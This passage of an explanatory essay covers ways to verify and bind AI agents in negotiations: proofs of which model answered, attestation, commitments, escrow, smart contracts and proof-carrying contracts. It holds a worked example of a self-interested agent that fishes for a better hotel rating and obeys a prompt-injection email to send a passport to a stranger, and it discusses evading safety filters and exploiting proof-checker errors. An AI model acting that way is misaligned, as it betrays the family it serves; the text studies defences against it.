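| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 17 billion | 110 |

The only proof for Maverick before FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number. Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and checking each proof takes about 17 seconds. Sable proves a 4,096-token request for 6.4 cents, so ten such requests would add 64 cents to the cost of selling the bicycle.

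The proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and it does not detect whether someone has cut the reply short. If the seller's model wrote "I accept $55 if you pay for delivery", someone could remove everything after the price and the proof would still pass. Sable covers every token and the rule for stopping, but it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights.

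A proof also ties a reply only to a fingerprint, so the buyer has to know which model has that fingerprint. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's fingerprint from them. For a private model, the buyer might rely on an independent evaluator who has tested the model with that fingerprint. Anthropic suggests this use for FlashProve.

The proof system itself may contain mistakes. Anthropic's Claude helped build FlashProve, and the team proved the protocol's main guarantees in Lean because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to read the Lean statements to check.

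### Repeating a sample of the work

A buyer who has the same model can instead repeat some of the seller's computation and compare the results. Rounding complicates the comparison. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always chose its most likely next token.

The method compares tokens one at a time. A model scores each possible next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If both sides start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same random numbers. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the rest usually differ because the top totals were nearly tied.

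Suppose the verifier's totals are 6.21 for "accept" and 6.20 for "decline", and the seller's agent wrote "decline". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 3 would suggest a different model or an altered reply. Averaging such gaps over 300 tokens almost perfectly separated the advertised model from a cheaper copy that stored each weight in four bits.

Averages work well for checking whether a supplier has switched models, but they are less useful for a single sale, which may depend on one word. When two answers are nearly tied, a seller could also choose whichever suited it, and the verifier would attribute the difference to rounding.

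Another version of the method needs only two tokens to detect the four-bit copy, because the seller also sends compressed values from inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues warn that such values show only that the model could have processed the text. The seller could write every message by hand, run the model on the finished text and send values that match perfectly.

Both versions require the verifier to have the weights, and buyers usually don't have the weights of private models. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs to avoid this requirement. The seller runs its model normally, commits to a record of the computation, and then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. If a fraction *s* of the work is incorrect, *k* random checks all miss it with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

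If half the work is bad, the chance that all 105 checks miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A dishonest seller could privately retry until the selection of checks missed all the bad work, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would have only about a 1 in 2⁴¹ (one in two trillion) chance of success.

Under the default settings, though, a seller can get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song designed the system to catch providers who save money by running a smaller model, and says it is not guaranteed to catch small changes to the output. Changing "decline" to "accept" would sell the bicycle, even though it saves no computation. Reducing the tolerance from 50% to 10% raises the number of checks across the whole system from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6.

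### Other programs, later changes and bad programs

All these methods can show that a certain program ran, but not that it was the only one. The seller's verified program might order the courier while a second program, on a different machine, cancels the order.

One suggested remedy is to use up the seller's spare computing power. If the seller's machine can do 100 units of work per second and the agreed program needs 60, the buyer could require the machine to spend the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving no capacity for a second program. But the buyer would have to know the machine's exact capacity, and the seller could find a faster way to solve the puzzles or rent another computer.

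It is more practical to give the verified program sole control of whatever matters. In a design from Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, which noze describes, a server releases secret keys only to a machine whose measurement is correct. A courier company could likewise accept instructions only with a key that the verified program holds. The Airlock, the program that checks proofs in Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts, also depends on attestation, because both parties verify the running copy before they sign. Even with these measures, the seller could still keep the garage locked when the courier arrives.

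A measurement usually describes what the hardware loaded at launch, so it can also miss later changes to the software. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions when a request first enters the system. The monitor does not check agents that the request reaches later, including those in other organisations. Jin and colleagues produce a new report for every message, but their program loads the private agent after the measurement. If a flaw in the public program lets the agent run its own commands, the agent could bypass the safety filter. They suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, so that the private part contains no executable code.

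*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's conduct as well. Its system, AEGIS, checks whether the actions it observes stay within limits derived from the agent's authorised job.

Even a perfect identity check is no evidence that a program will behave well. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a trusted execution environment "will faithfully execute whatever code it is given". If the seller runs DefectBot, attestation will confirm only which program is running. Jin and colleagues warn against treating their reports as proof of safety. One of the filters they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can practise evading a filter whose code is public.

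### Building a successor together

Some writers on AI safety have proposed that two agents that cannot verify each other should build a third agent. They would design it together to pursue a compromise between their goals, assemble it where both can watch, and give it the authority to carry out their agreement.

In the bicycle sale, the successor could be a short program, run on a neutral machine, that controls the buyer's $55 and a locker containing the bicycle. It would open the locker for the buyer and release the money to the seller. Both agents could inspect this new program from its first line, and neither would have to examine the other's weights or search for its other programs.

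Critics object that trusting the successor repeats the original problem, because each agent still has to confirm that the program they approved is the one running. That requires attestation or a host that both trust. Either agent might also hold back some of what it promised to hand over, or secretly build another agent to work against the successor. The two agents also have to agree on the successor's design, including the price.

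Supporters reply that a successor with both sides' resources could outcompete an agent working against it. That assumes both sides have already handed over their resources, but each was afraid to go first. The proposal is therefore most useful when each side can see the other give up control. With a bicycle and $55, they can check a locker and a bank balance, but an agent that hands over its weights may have kept a copy.

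## Cryptographic commitments, hidden comparison and escrow

Many deals require much less than proof of which program the other side is running. Suppose the two agents each name one price instead of haggling. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the bicycle sells for the midpoint. Whoever names a price second has an advantage. If the seller's agent says $50, the buyer's agent can also say $50 and pay no more. Over a network, neither agent can be sure that the other won't wait to see its price first.

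### Fixing a price before revealing it

A commitment scheme is a cryptographic method for fixing a value now and revealing it later without being able to change it. With one, the order no longer matters:

1. The seller's agent chooses a price *m* and a long random number *r*. It computes *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is a hash function, and sends only *c*.
2. The buyer's agent does the same with its own price and random number.
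3. Once each agent has the other's hash, both reveal their prices and random numbers.
4. Each agent recomputes the other's hash and rejects a price that does not match.

Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares the commitment *c* to a locked, opaque box. The scheme must be hiding, meaning the recipient learns nothing about the contents. Formally, an attacker who picks two messages and receives a commitment to one of them, chosen at random, cannot guess which one it is noticeably more than half the time. The scheme must also be binding, meaning nobody can feasibly produce one commitment that opens to two different messages.

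The random number keeps the price hidden. If the seller's agent sent only H(50), the buyer's agent could hash every whole-dollar price up to $200 and look for a match. Even with prices in cents, this would take only 20,000 hashes, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. Silde (2024) points out in *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge* that a bare hash hides a message only if the message is unpredictable. With a 128-bit random number, Rotem's bound implies that even an attacker who computes 2⁸⁰ hashes improves on a coin toss by only about one in 280 trillion.

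Binding depends on the length of the hash. An attacker who wants to open one commitment in two ways can compare every pair of hashes computed so far, so 2⁸⁰ attempts would be more than enough to find a match among 128-bit hashes. With 256-bit hashes, the same number of attempts has about a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of finding one. Both estimates assume that the hash function is perfectly random, which nobody has proved of any real hash function.

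An agent can still defeat the scheme by copying the other agent's commitment. The buyer's agent could send the seller's *c* back as its own commitment, wait for the seller's agent to reveal $50 and *r*, and then reveal the same two numbers, so that it pays exactly what the seller asked. Including the sender's name in the hash prevents this.

Agents can also use a commitment to toss a coin, for instance to decide who makes the first offer. The seller's agent commits to a 0 or a 1, the buyer's agent announces a 0 or a 1, and the seller's agent then opens its commitment. The seller goes first if the two numbers match. The result is fair as long as at least one agent chose at random, but the seller's agent learns the result first and could refuse to open its commitment if it has lost.

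All commitment schemes have that weakness, because they bind a party to a statement but not to an action. Albayaydh and Zhao propose a message format for sealed-bid auctions in which a bidder sends a hash of its bid and later reveals the bid, so no bidder can adjust its bid after seeing the others. A winning bidder could still decline to pay, as a seller's agent that has revealed $50 could still keep the bicycle.

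### Comparing limits in secret

Opening the commitments reveals both prices, even when no deal is possible. The agents might prefer to learn only whether the seller's $40 limit is at or below the buyer's $70. Yao posed this kind of problem in the 1982 paper *Protocols for Secure Computations*, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth.

For example, a buyer who will pay up to $70 and a seller who will accept $40 or more can check whether their limits overlap by using ten boxes labelled $10 to $100. The buyer puts a slip saying "yes" in every box up to $70 and "no" in the others, then locks them all. The seller removes the label from the $40 box, destroys the other nine boxes and hands this one back. The buyer unlocks it, finds "yes" and tells the seller. The buyer has learned only that the seller's limit is $70 or less, and the seller has learned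 only that the buyer's is $40 or more.

Encryption can replace the boxes. The buyer's agent encrypts ten answers and sends them in order. The seller's agent picks the fourth and scrambles it, using a type of encryption that lets anyone change the encrypted text without changing the message inside. The buyer's agent can decrypt the result but cannot tell which of the ten it was. A dishonest buyer's agent could encrypt a different number in each position instead of "yes" or "no", and so discover the seller's exact limit. The seller's agent should therefore demand a zero-knowledge proof that the buyer's agent filled in the list properly.

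*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system that begins with such a hidden comparison, using a different method. The comparison takes 120 milliseconds on a fast device. The agents then bargain, attaching to each offer a zero-knowledge proof that the price lies within the sender's private range.

None of this stops an agent from entering a false limit. The seller's agent could take the $60 box and learn from a "yes" that the buyer will pay at least $60. If it could repeat the comparison, it could find any whole-dollar limit between $1 and $100 within seven tries. Allowing only one comparison makes a false entry riskier, because a "no" might end a deal that was worth making.

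Each side still has a reason to misstate its limit if the software also sets the price halfway between the two entries. If the seller and buyer enter their true limits of $40 and $70, the price is $55, but the seller could get $65 by entering $60 instead. Suppose each side knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. In one equilibrium, the seller enters $51.67 and the buyer $55, and the bicycle sells for $53.33. If the range extends to $160, they enter $66.67 and $60, and the sale fails even though both would have gained from a price between $40 and $70. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no pricing rule can completely solve this problem.

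An agent's offers can also reveal a limit that cryptography has protected. A buyer's agent might open at $45 and raise its offer in ten equal steps until it reaches its limit. A seller's agent that knows this rule can calculate the limit from a second offer of $47.50, because ten steps of $2.50 from $45 lead to $70. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations by buyers who followed similar rules, with limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Three machine-learning models estimated the limits closely in 82% to 83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average.

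Adding random noise to the offers reduced the models' success to between 33% and 40%. It also cut the rate of completed deals from 97% to 90% and made negotiations about 1.4 times as long. The drop in success probably overstates the protection, since the models had trained only on offers without noise. The simulated buyers' limits were also unusually easy to infer, because their offers always moved toward the exact limit.

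### Disclosing only if the other side does

Secrecy can prevent a deal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first proposes a division, and the second can accept it or fight. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers little, and a strong second country goes to war. The second country could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. It therefore keeps them out, and the two countries fight a war that an honest disclosure could have prevented.

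DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that discloses private information only if the other side's program will also disclose its own and then carry out the agreed plan. The second country would admit inspectors only after confirming that the first was bound not to attack. They prove that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could get if the others punished it, including every efficient one. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply because it assumes that parties can misreport their limits, whereas here every disclosure is true.

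They also describe a working version that extends GroundedFairBot. Like GroundedFairBot, it has a small probability *e* of cooperating without checking, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If *e* is 0.01 and the highest possible payoff is 5 points, a cheater can gain at most about 0.1 points.

The assumption that disclosures are true is more reasonable for armies than for bicycle sales, because inspectors can count tanks but cannot check a claim that $40 is the least the seller would accept. The seller's agent could show a signed mandate stating a limit, but a seller who expected others to read the mandate could write $55 in it.

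Reading a program may also expose the private information stored in it before anyone agrees to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's code and report only what each program decides to do or disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to inventions. An inventor has to explain an idea before anyone will pay for it, but a buyer who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. In the paper's scheme, the inventor's agent and the buyer's agent meet inside a trusted execution environment. The buyer gives its agent a spending limit, the inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the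 inventor. If either withdraws, the hardware deletes everything.

In the model, the price follows Nash's rule, so an idea worth $1 million with the buyer's investment and $200,000 without it sells for $600,000, halfway between the two. A budget cap limits the damage if the buyer's agent makes a mistake.

The hardware can fail too, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines from several providers. Suppose each provider that takes part in a theft has an even chance of being caught. A single provider that holds the whole secret has a reason to steal it only if the secret is worth more than the penalty. If three providers have to collude, the secret must be worth more than 21 times the penalty.

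Such a scheme also needs agents that disclose more once they have good evidence that they are protected. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten language models as inventors' agents. A judge model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt told agents they were not in protected hardware and 0.45 when it told them they were. When a tool also reported that attestation had failed, the average fell to 0.09, and every model disclosed less.

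A report that attestation had passed raised the average only to 0.47, and the effect varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53. No protected hardware was involved, and there is some reason for a model to discount a report it cannot check. Ordinary software could check the hardware's signature before starting the agent, but the agent would still have to act on the result. The higher average also shows a weakness, since an unsupported sentence in the prompt was enough to increase disclosure.

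### Escrow and smart contracts

An invention is information, so the same hardware can hold both the goods and the payment. For a bicycle, the agents can put only the money under a program's control. Such an escrow could work as follows:

1. The buyer's agent deposits $55 and the seller's agent confirms that it has arrived.
2. The seller hands the bicycle to the courier.
3. If the courier reports delivery by Friday, the program releases the $55 to the seller.
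4. If Friday passes without a report, the program refunds the buyer.

Unlike a hash, escrow binds the parties' actions. Keeping the bicycle now earns the seller nothing instead of $55, while shipping it earns $15. The buyer can no longer take delivery and refuse to pay.

A smart contract is a program that carries out such steps on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single party can alter it. Like the contracts that require a proof before each action, it prevents breaches instead of punishing them. The parties have to trust the code, but they don't have to trust each other or an escrow company.

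The contract's code cannot inspect the bicycle, so it relies on reports from outside sources, which blockchain developers call oracles. It acts on these reports without checking whether they are true. A courier's report of delivery would therefore release the $55 even if the parcel didn't contain the bicycle. If the contract instead pays only when the buyer confirms that the bicycle works, the buyer can keep a working bicycle, say nothing and collect the refund. If it pays unless the buyer complains, the buyer can block payment by inventing a fault.

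The parties could appoint three inspectors and go by the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. But three AI inspectors running on the same model and looking at the same photographs would probably make the same mistakes, so adding more would help little.

Even with accurate reports, a contract can fail because of faults in its code, which need a different remedy. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016, attackers drained about $50 million from it through a fault in its withdrawal code. The contract sent money to an investor before reducing the investor's recorded balance, so the attackers' program could respond to each payment by requesting another before the balance changed. In a badly written escrow program, a buyer could use the same method to collect one $55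 refund many times, out of other people's deposits.

The programmers had not intended this. Trying to prove that no investor could withdraw more than their balance would have exposed the fault, because the proof would have failed. Most of the Ethereum community then agreed to change the shared record and return the money. This helped the investors, but the change also showed that enough people acting together can override a smart contract.

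Terra's code, by contrast, worked as written. Terra issued a digital currency called UST that was meant to stay worth one dollar. Anyone could exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA, which the system created on demand. With LUNA at $50, redeeming one UST created 0.02 LUNA, but with LUNA at 50 cents, it created two. In May 2022, many holders tried to get out of UST at once. Their redemptions created more LUNA, which lowered its price, so later redemptions created even more. About $45 billion of market value disappeared within a week.

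Proving that Terra's code followed its rules would not have helped, because the rules worked only while people had confidence in LUNA. An escrow contract holding 55 UST at the time could have released all 55 to the seller on schedule, after the tokens had lost most of their value.

### When the power to commit does harm

The parties could avoid outside reporters by locking up the $55 until both sign a statement of who gets it, but then either could refuse to sign unless it got a larger share. A seller could also use a smart contract to make such a threat before the sale, by depositing $30 that it forfeits if it sells the bicycle for less than $65. Selling for $55 would then cost the seller more than it gained, so the buyer would have good reason to believe the seller would refuse that price. The buyer's best reply is to pay $65 and gain $5.

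The seller gains by acting first, but the buyer could instead do the same thing first and insist on $45. In the table, a flexible party accepts the demand of a party that insists, and two flexible parties settle on $55.

| | Buyer is flexible | Buyer insists on $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is flexible | $15, $15 | $5, $25 |
| Seller insists on $65 | $25, $5 | $0, $0 |

Game theorists call this structure Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has no move that is always better, because a party does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by giving way if the other insists. The party that first commits to insisting, and shows the other that it has, therefore gets $25.

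If neither side can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each insists two-thirds of the time. The sale then fails in four cases out of nine, and each side gains $8.33 on average, although each could have gained $15. Hiding the demands with hashes would not help, because neither side has a reason to give way to a demand it cannot yet read.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences may rush to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Thinking about the other side can even be a disadvantage, because an agent that foresees a stubborn opponent has a reason to give way. The agent might do better to commit before thinking the matter through.

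Verification can make the race worse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that aggressive commitments become more attractive when others can confirm them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* adds that delay is also a problem, since two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. With the bicycle's $30 surplus, the seller would insist on $58 and the buyer on $52, so there would be no sale.

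Several proposals are meant to remove the reward for committing first. For example, the agents could agree to a waiting period before any commitment becomes final, during which each can withdraw a demand that clashes with the other's. But they might then race to commit to a rule for deciding whether to withdraw.

Another reply is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the buyer considers $55 fair and accepts a demand for $65 slightly less than 60% of the time. A seller who insists on $65 then earns less on average than the $15 it would earn by asking for $55. If the seller sincerely considers $57 fair, the buyer can accept that price 88% of the time without making the extra $2 profitable to ask for. Small disagreements about fairness therefore seldom prevent a sale. The policy works only if the seller learns of it before locking in a demand, so it is itself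 a commitment that the buyer benefits from making early.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) originally proposed that an agent avoid simulating its opponent until it has committed. Its author then found a potentially fatal flaw, and claimed only that the method may stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

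A safe Pareto improvement is meant to reduce the losses from clashes without settling what is fair. It changes how agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as before, whatever strategies they had planned. Suppose both principals tell their agents to bargain as if a clash still meant no sale, but agree that after a clash the bicycle will sell for $55 anyway. The agents make the same demands as before, but each principal now gains $15 after a clash instead of nothing, which raises the average gain from $8.33 to $15. A seller who gets a price of $65 by committing first keeps that advantage, so has no reason to object.

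This depends on the agents continuing to bargain as before. If a seller secretly told its agent that clashes were now harmless, the agent would insist every time, and the seller would average $18.33 against a buyer who kept to the plan. Each side therefore needs a way to check the other. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study improvements that rely only on promises the other players could see being broken by watching the game, such as a promise never to use a particular move. They find that determining whether such an improvement exists can be computationally hard. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents may not adopt these improvements even when they exist, because an AI or a person overseeing it may already have made a commitment that rules them out.

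## Contracts that require a proof before each action

A smart contract can hold the buyer's $55, but it controls only what happens on a blockchain. Agents also book rooms, send documents and spend money through ordinary services. Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts to bind agents in these dealings by requiring a proof before each action.

The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1997. Working out whether a stranger's program is safe can be very hard, so the program's author supplies a proof of safety along with the code, and the recipient only has to check it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 takes some searching, but multiplying 101 by 103 takes only a moment. The recipient doesn't have to trust the author, because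 a false proof fails the check.

### The parts of a contract

In the travel example, the agency's agent has to arrange a three-night trip for the family and obtain a visa. The contract has these parts:

- Clauses, which must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7.
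- A goal, which is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa.
- Tools, which are the only actions the agent can take. It can ask for a hotel's rating, book a room, download mail, send the passport and claim payment.
- A model of each tool, which is a formal description of everything that might happen while the tool runs.
- An expert for judgements that no formula captures. Here it is an AI model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews.
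- Rules for ending the contract. The agency receives a 300-euro escrow, separate from the travel budget, when its agent proves the goal. The family gets the escrow back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, an isolated program that holds the passport and the 300 euros. The agent attaches a proof to each tool call. The Airlock works out what the proof has to establish, checks it, and carries out the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again. The agent can write the proofs itself or leave them to a separate program.

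### What each proof must establish

Let *s* be a state of the system, such as the money committed so far, the rooms booked and the documents sent. Let C(*s*) mean that *s* satisfies every clause, and let D(*s*, *t*) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call that starts in state *s* could pass through state *t*. The agent may not know the exact state, because the contract hides some information from it. The proof must therefore cover every state *s* that satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see. For each one, it must show that:

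1. D(*s*, *t*) holds for at least one state *t*;
2. C(*t*) holds for every state *t* for which D(*s*, *t*) holds.

Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book a 500-euro room in a hotel rated 8. The total would stay at 900 if the hotel refuses and rise to 1,400 if it accepts. Both totals are within the budget, so the proof needs only simple arithmetic. If the room costs 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, so the required statement is false and has no valid proof.

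The first condition is needed because a statement about every possible outcome is automatically true if there are no outcomes. Without it, a call outside the model's scope would pass. The condition also controls payment. The payment tool's model allows no outcome until the goal holds, so the agent cannot prove that claiming payment early is acceptable.

The system can change while the agent prepares its proof, for example because new mail arrives. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs its own control step. Each request therefore gives a maximum number of control steps, and the proof must cover every state that could arise within that many steps. If the proof arrives later, the call does not run.

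The control step also keeps the clauses true when the agent does nothing. In another of Ciliberto and colleagues' examples, a company lets an agent run computing jobs on a fixed budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost 10 euros a minute, and stopping them takes up to three minutes. If the control step won't check the bill again for five minutes, the bill could rise by 80 euros before the jobs stop, so the control step must stop them now if the bill has passed 920 euros.

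### A session with a self-interested agent

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the travel contract with an agent that puts the agency's interests first. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent asks the expert, which gives the hotel a 5. The agent asks again to try to get a better rating, but receives the recorded 5. It then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books the first night for 900 euros.

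Later, the agent downloads an email that claims to come from the visa office and tells it to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. The agent obeys this prompt injection, but the Airlock rejects the call because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock does not have to recognise the email as an attack. The agent cannot leak the passport another way either, because it never receives the passport's contents and every tool that can send the passport records the recipient.

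After booking the other two nights, the agent claims its payment. The Airlock rejects the claim because the visa is still pending. The agent sends the passport to the consulate, which grants the visa, and the agent claims again. The Airlock then releases the 300 euros without asking the family, so the family cannot refuse to pay for completed work.

The clauses still leave the agency a lot of freedom. The Airlock rejected the Belvedere for its missing or low rating, not for the commission. If the expert had given it a 7, the agent could have booked it even if a better hotel cost less. If the consulate refused the visa after the agent had booked the rooms, the family would get back the 300-euro escrow, but no clause in the example covers the cost of the rooms.

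A contract for the bicycle could forbid the seller's agent from sending the seller's address to anyone except the courier. Such a clause might have prevented the unexpected visit to Matt Robb.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem is that once the contract starts, its clauses hold at every moment until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. This follows by induction, because the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and any call or control step that begins in such a state passes only through such states.

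Under a second theorem, the contract closes in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it pays the agency, or it terminates under the agreed rules. It can pay the agency only if the goal held when payment began. If the contract has a deadline, payment or termination must begin by then.

These theorems concern the Airlock's records. Two further results extend them to the real world and to every possible agent, including a malicious one. Together, the guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

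| What must be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only true statements | The agent "proves" that it may send the passport anywhere |
| Each tool's model covers everything that can happen during a call | A booking adds a fee that the model leaves out |
| The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and its control step keeps them true | The control step waits too long and misses the deadline |
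| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the recipient after the Airlock checks the proof |
| The records remain true | The records show a room that the hotel has cancelled |
| The clauses and goal capture what the parties want | The agent books rooms for the wrong dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent pays with a card number that it has kept |

The first four are enough for the clauses to hold in the records. The next two connect the records to the world, and the last extends the result to every agent. None of them requires the agent to be honest or competent.

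Some of these assumptions can be partly proved. To keep payments within the budget, the Airlock records a spending limit for each payment before requesting authorisation from the payment provider. If the recorded limits are 900, 500 and 500 euros, and the provider never charges more than a limit, the total cannot exceed 1,900 euros, even if some charges arrive late. If the Airlock recorded a payment only when the receipt arrived, the agent could commit the same money twice. The proof covers the Airlock's bookkeeping, but the parties still depend on the provider to charge within the limits.

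Hotel bookings are harder to prove, because a signed confirmation can prove that a booking service sent it, but the room stays available only if the hotel honours the booking. The parties have to decide whether the goal requires a confirmation or a room that the hotel still holds. Requiring a held room means getting a commitment from the hotel.

Isolation matters because an agent with its own access to the family's account could spend money without a proof. If the tool models accounted for every payment such an agent might make, the agent could never prove that a call was safe. The Airlock would then keep its guarantee only by rejecting every request, which would make the Airlock useless.

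To avoid repeating this analysis for each contract, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for services such as payments and bookings. Two modules can keep their separate proofs if neither makes changes that the other's proof rules out. For each remaining assumption, the parties would record whether they have proved it, made someone responsible for it, reduced the risk by testing or monitoring, or accepted the risk.

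### Remaining risks

Even a perfectly enforced contract can have the wrong terms. It might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates or destinations to match, so every call passes but the trip is unusable. A hotel could also write its description to get a high rating from the expert, the AI model that evaluates it. The parties can guard against this by testing the expert on misleading examples beforehand and specifying what evidence it may use.

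Privacy depends on where the agent's model runs. If it runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model, even though every tool call needs a proof.

The theorems also do not guarantee that the agent will finish the job, since an agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks no clause. An agent that does try may still fail to find a proof in time, and for some clauses no general method can determine whether a proof exists. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their theorems in Lean, but they leave it to future work to measure whether agents can complete useful tasks at an acceptable cost. They note that such a test must count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that rejected every action would never break a clause.

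Enforceable terms can also harm people outside the contract or make threats more credible. For example, a seller who would forfeit a deposit for accepting less than $65 can more credibly threaten to reject lower offers. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need extra approval, but do not say who should give it.

Finally, the paper covers only one agent acting under one contract. That fits a family hiring an agency, or a seller's agent that has to deliver a bicycle. It does not cover two agents that act on the same accounts, or an agency that passes part of the work to another agent. Ciliberto and colleagues leave those cases to a second paper.

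### Permission rules and message checks

Most existing safeguards use permission rules, which software can apply without a proof. For the travel contract, a rule might limit each night to 600 euros. Three nights then cost at most 1,800 euros, so the rule keeps the agent within the budget. But it would also reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 euros is within the budget.

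Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their proof requirement allows every call that any safe rule based on the same information would allow. When no program can decide in every case whether a call meets that requirement, every such rule must reject some safe calls. Proofs offer little advantage for simple clauses. A rule that tracked the running total would enforce the budget just as well, and a buyer who only wants to cap the price of a bicycle at $70 has little reason to use proofs. Proofs are more useful when the safety of an action depends on hidden information or on many possible outcomes.

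A lighter approach checks the form of messages rather than the effects of actions. Albayaydh and Zhao place a program between two negotiating agents that returns any message that breaks a fixed rule, such as an offer made after the deadline. The program delivers valid but suspicious messages with a warning, for example when an offer is worse for its sender than the previous one. But every concession on price fits that description, so a buyer's agent that raised its offer from $45 to $52 would trigger the warning even if it was bargaining sensibly.

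Albayaydh and Zhao tested the checks in their negotiations over two goods, running 30 negotiations for each model and condition. Compared with structured messages alone, the checks raised Llama 3.1 8B's average share of the best possible value from 76% to 78% and reduced the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary, from 15.2 to 8.3 percentage points. For Llama 4 Scout, the average fell from 84% to 83% and the standard deviation from 6.6 to 5.8 points. They consider the reduced variation their most robust result, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance. The checks also cannot make a seller ship the bicycle after the agents agree.

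### Errors in proof checkers

An agent could get around every clause in the contract by exploiting a soundness error, which lets a checker accept a false statement. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that got the checker to accept "0 = 1" could use it to "prove" that sending the passport to a stranger was allowed.

Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for such errors in proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. The search found seven soundness errors in Rocq, a long-established proof assistant that could also support Proof-Carrying Contracts. The errors were in Rocq's code, not in the logic it implements, and its developers fixed them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, replied that several independently written checkers can examine the same Lean proof. If a contract requires all of them to accept a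 proof, a false proof passes only if every checker wrongly accepts it.

Lean soon had similar problems. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness error that Patrick Hulin had found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit the error only by running malicious code in the same process as the checker, so it did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

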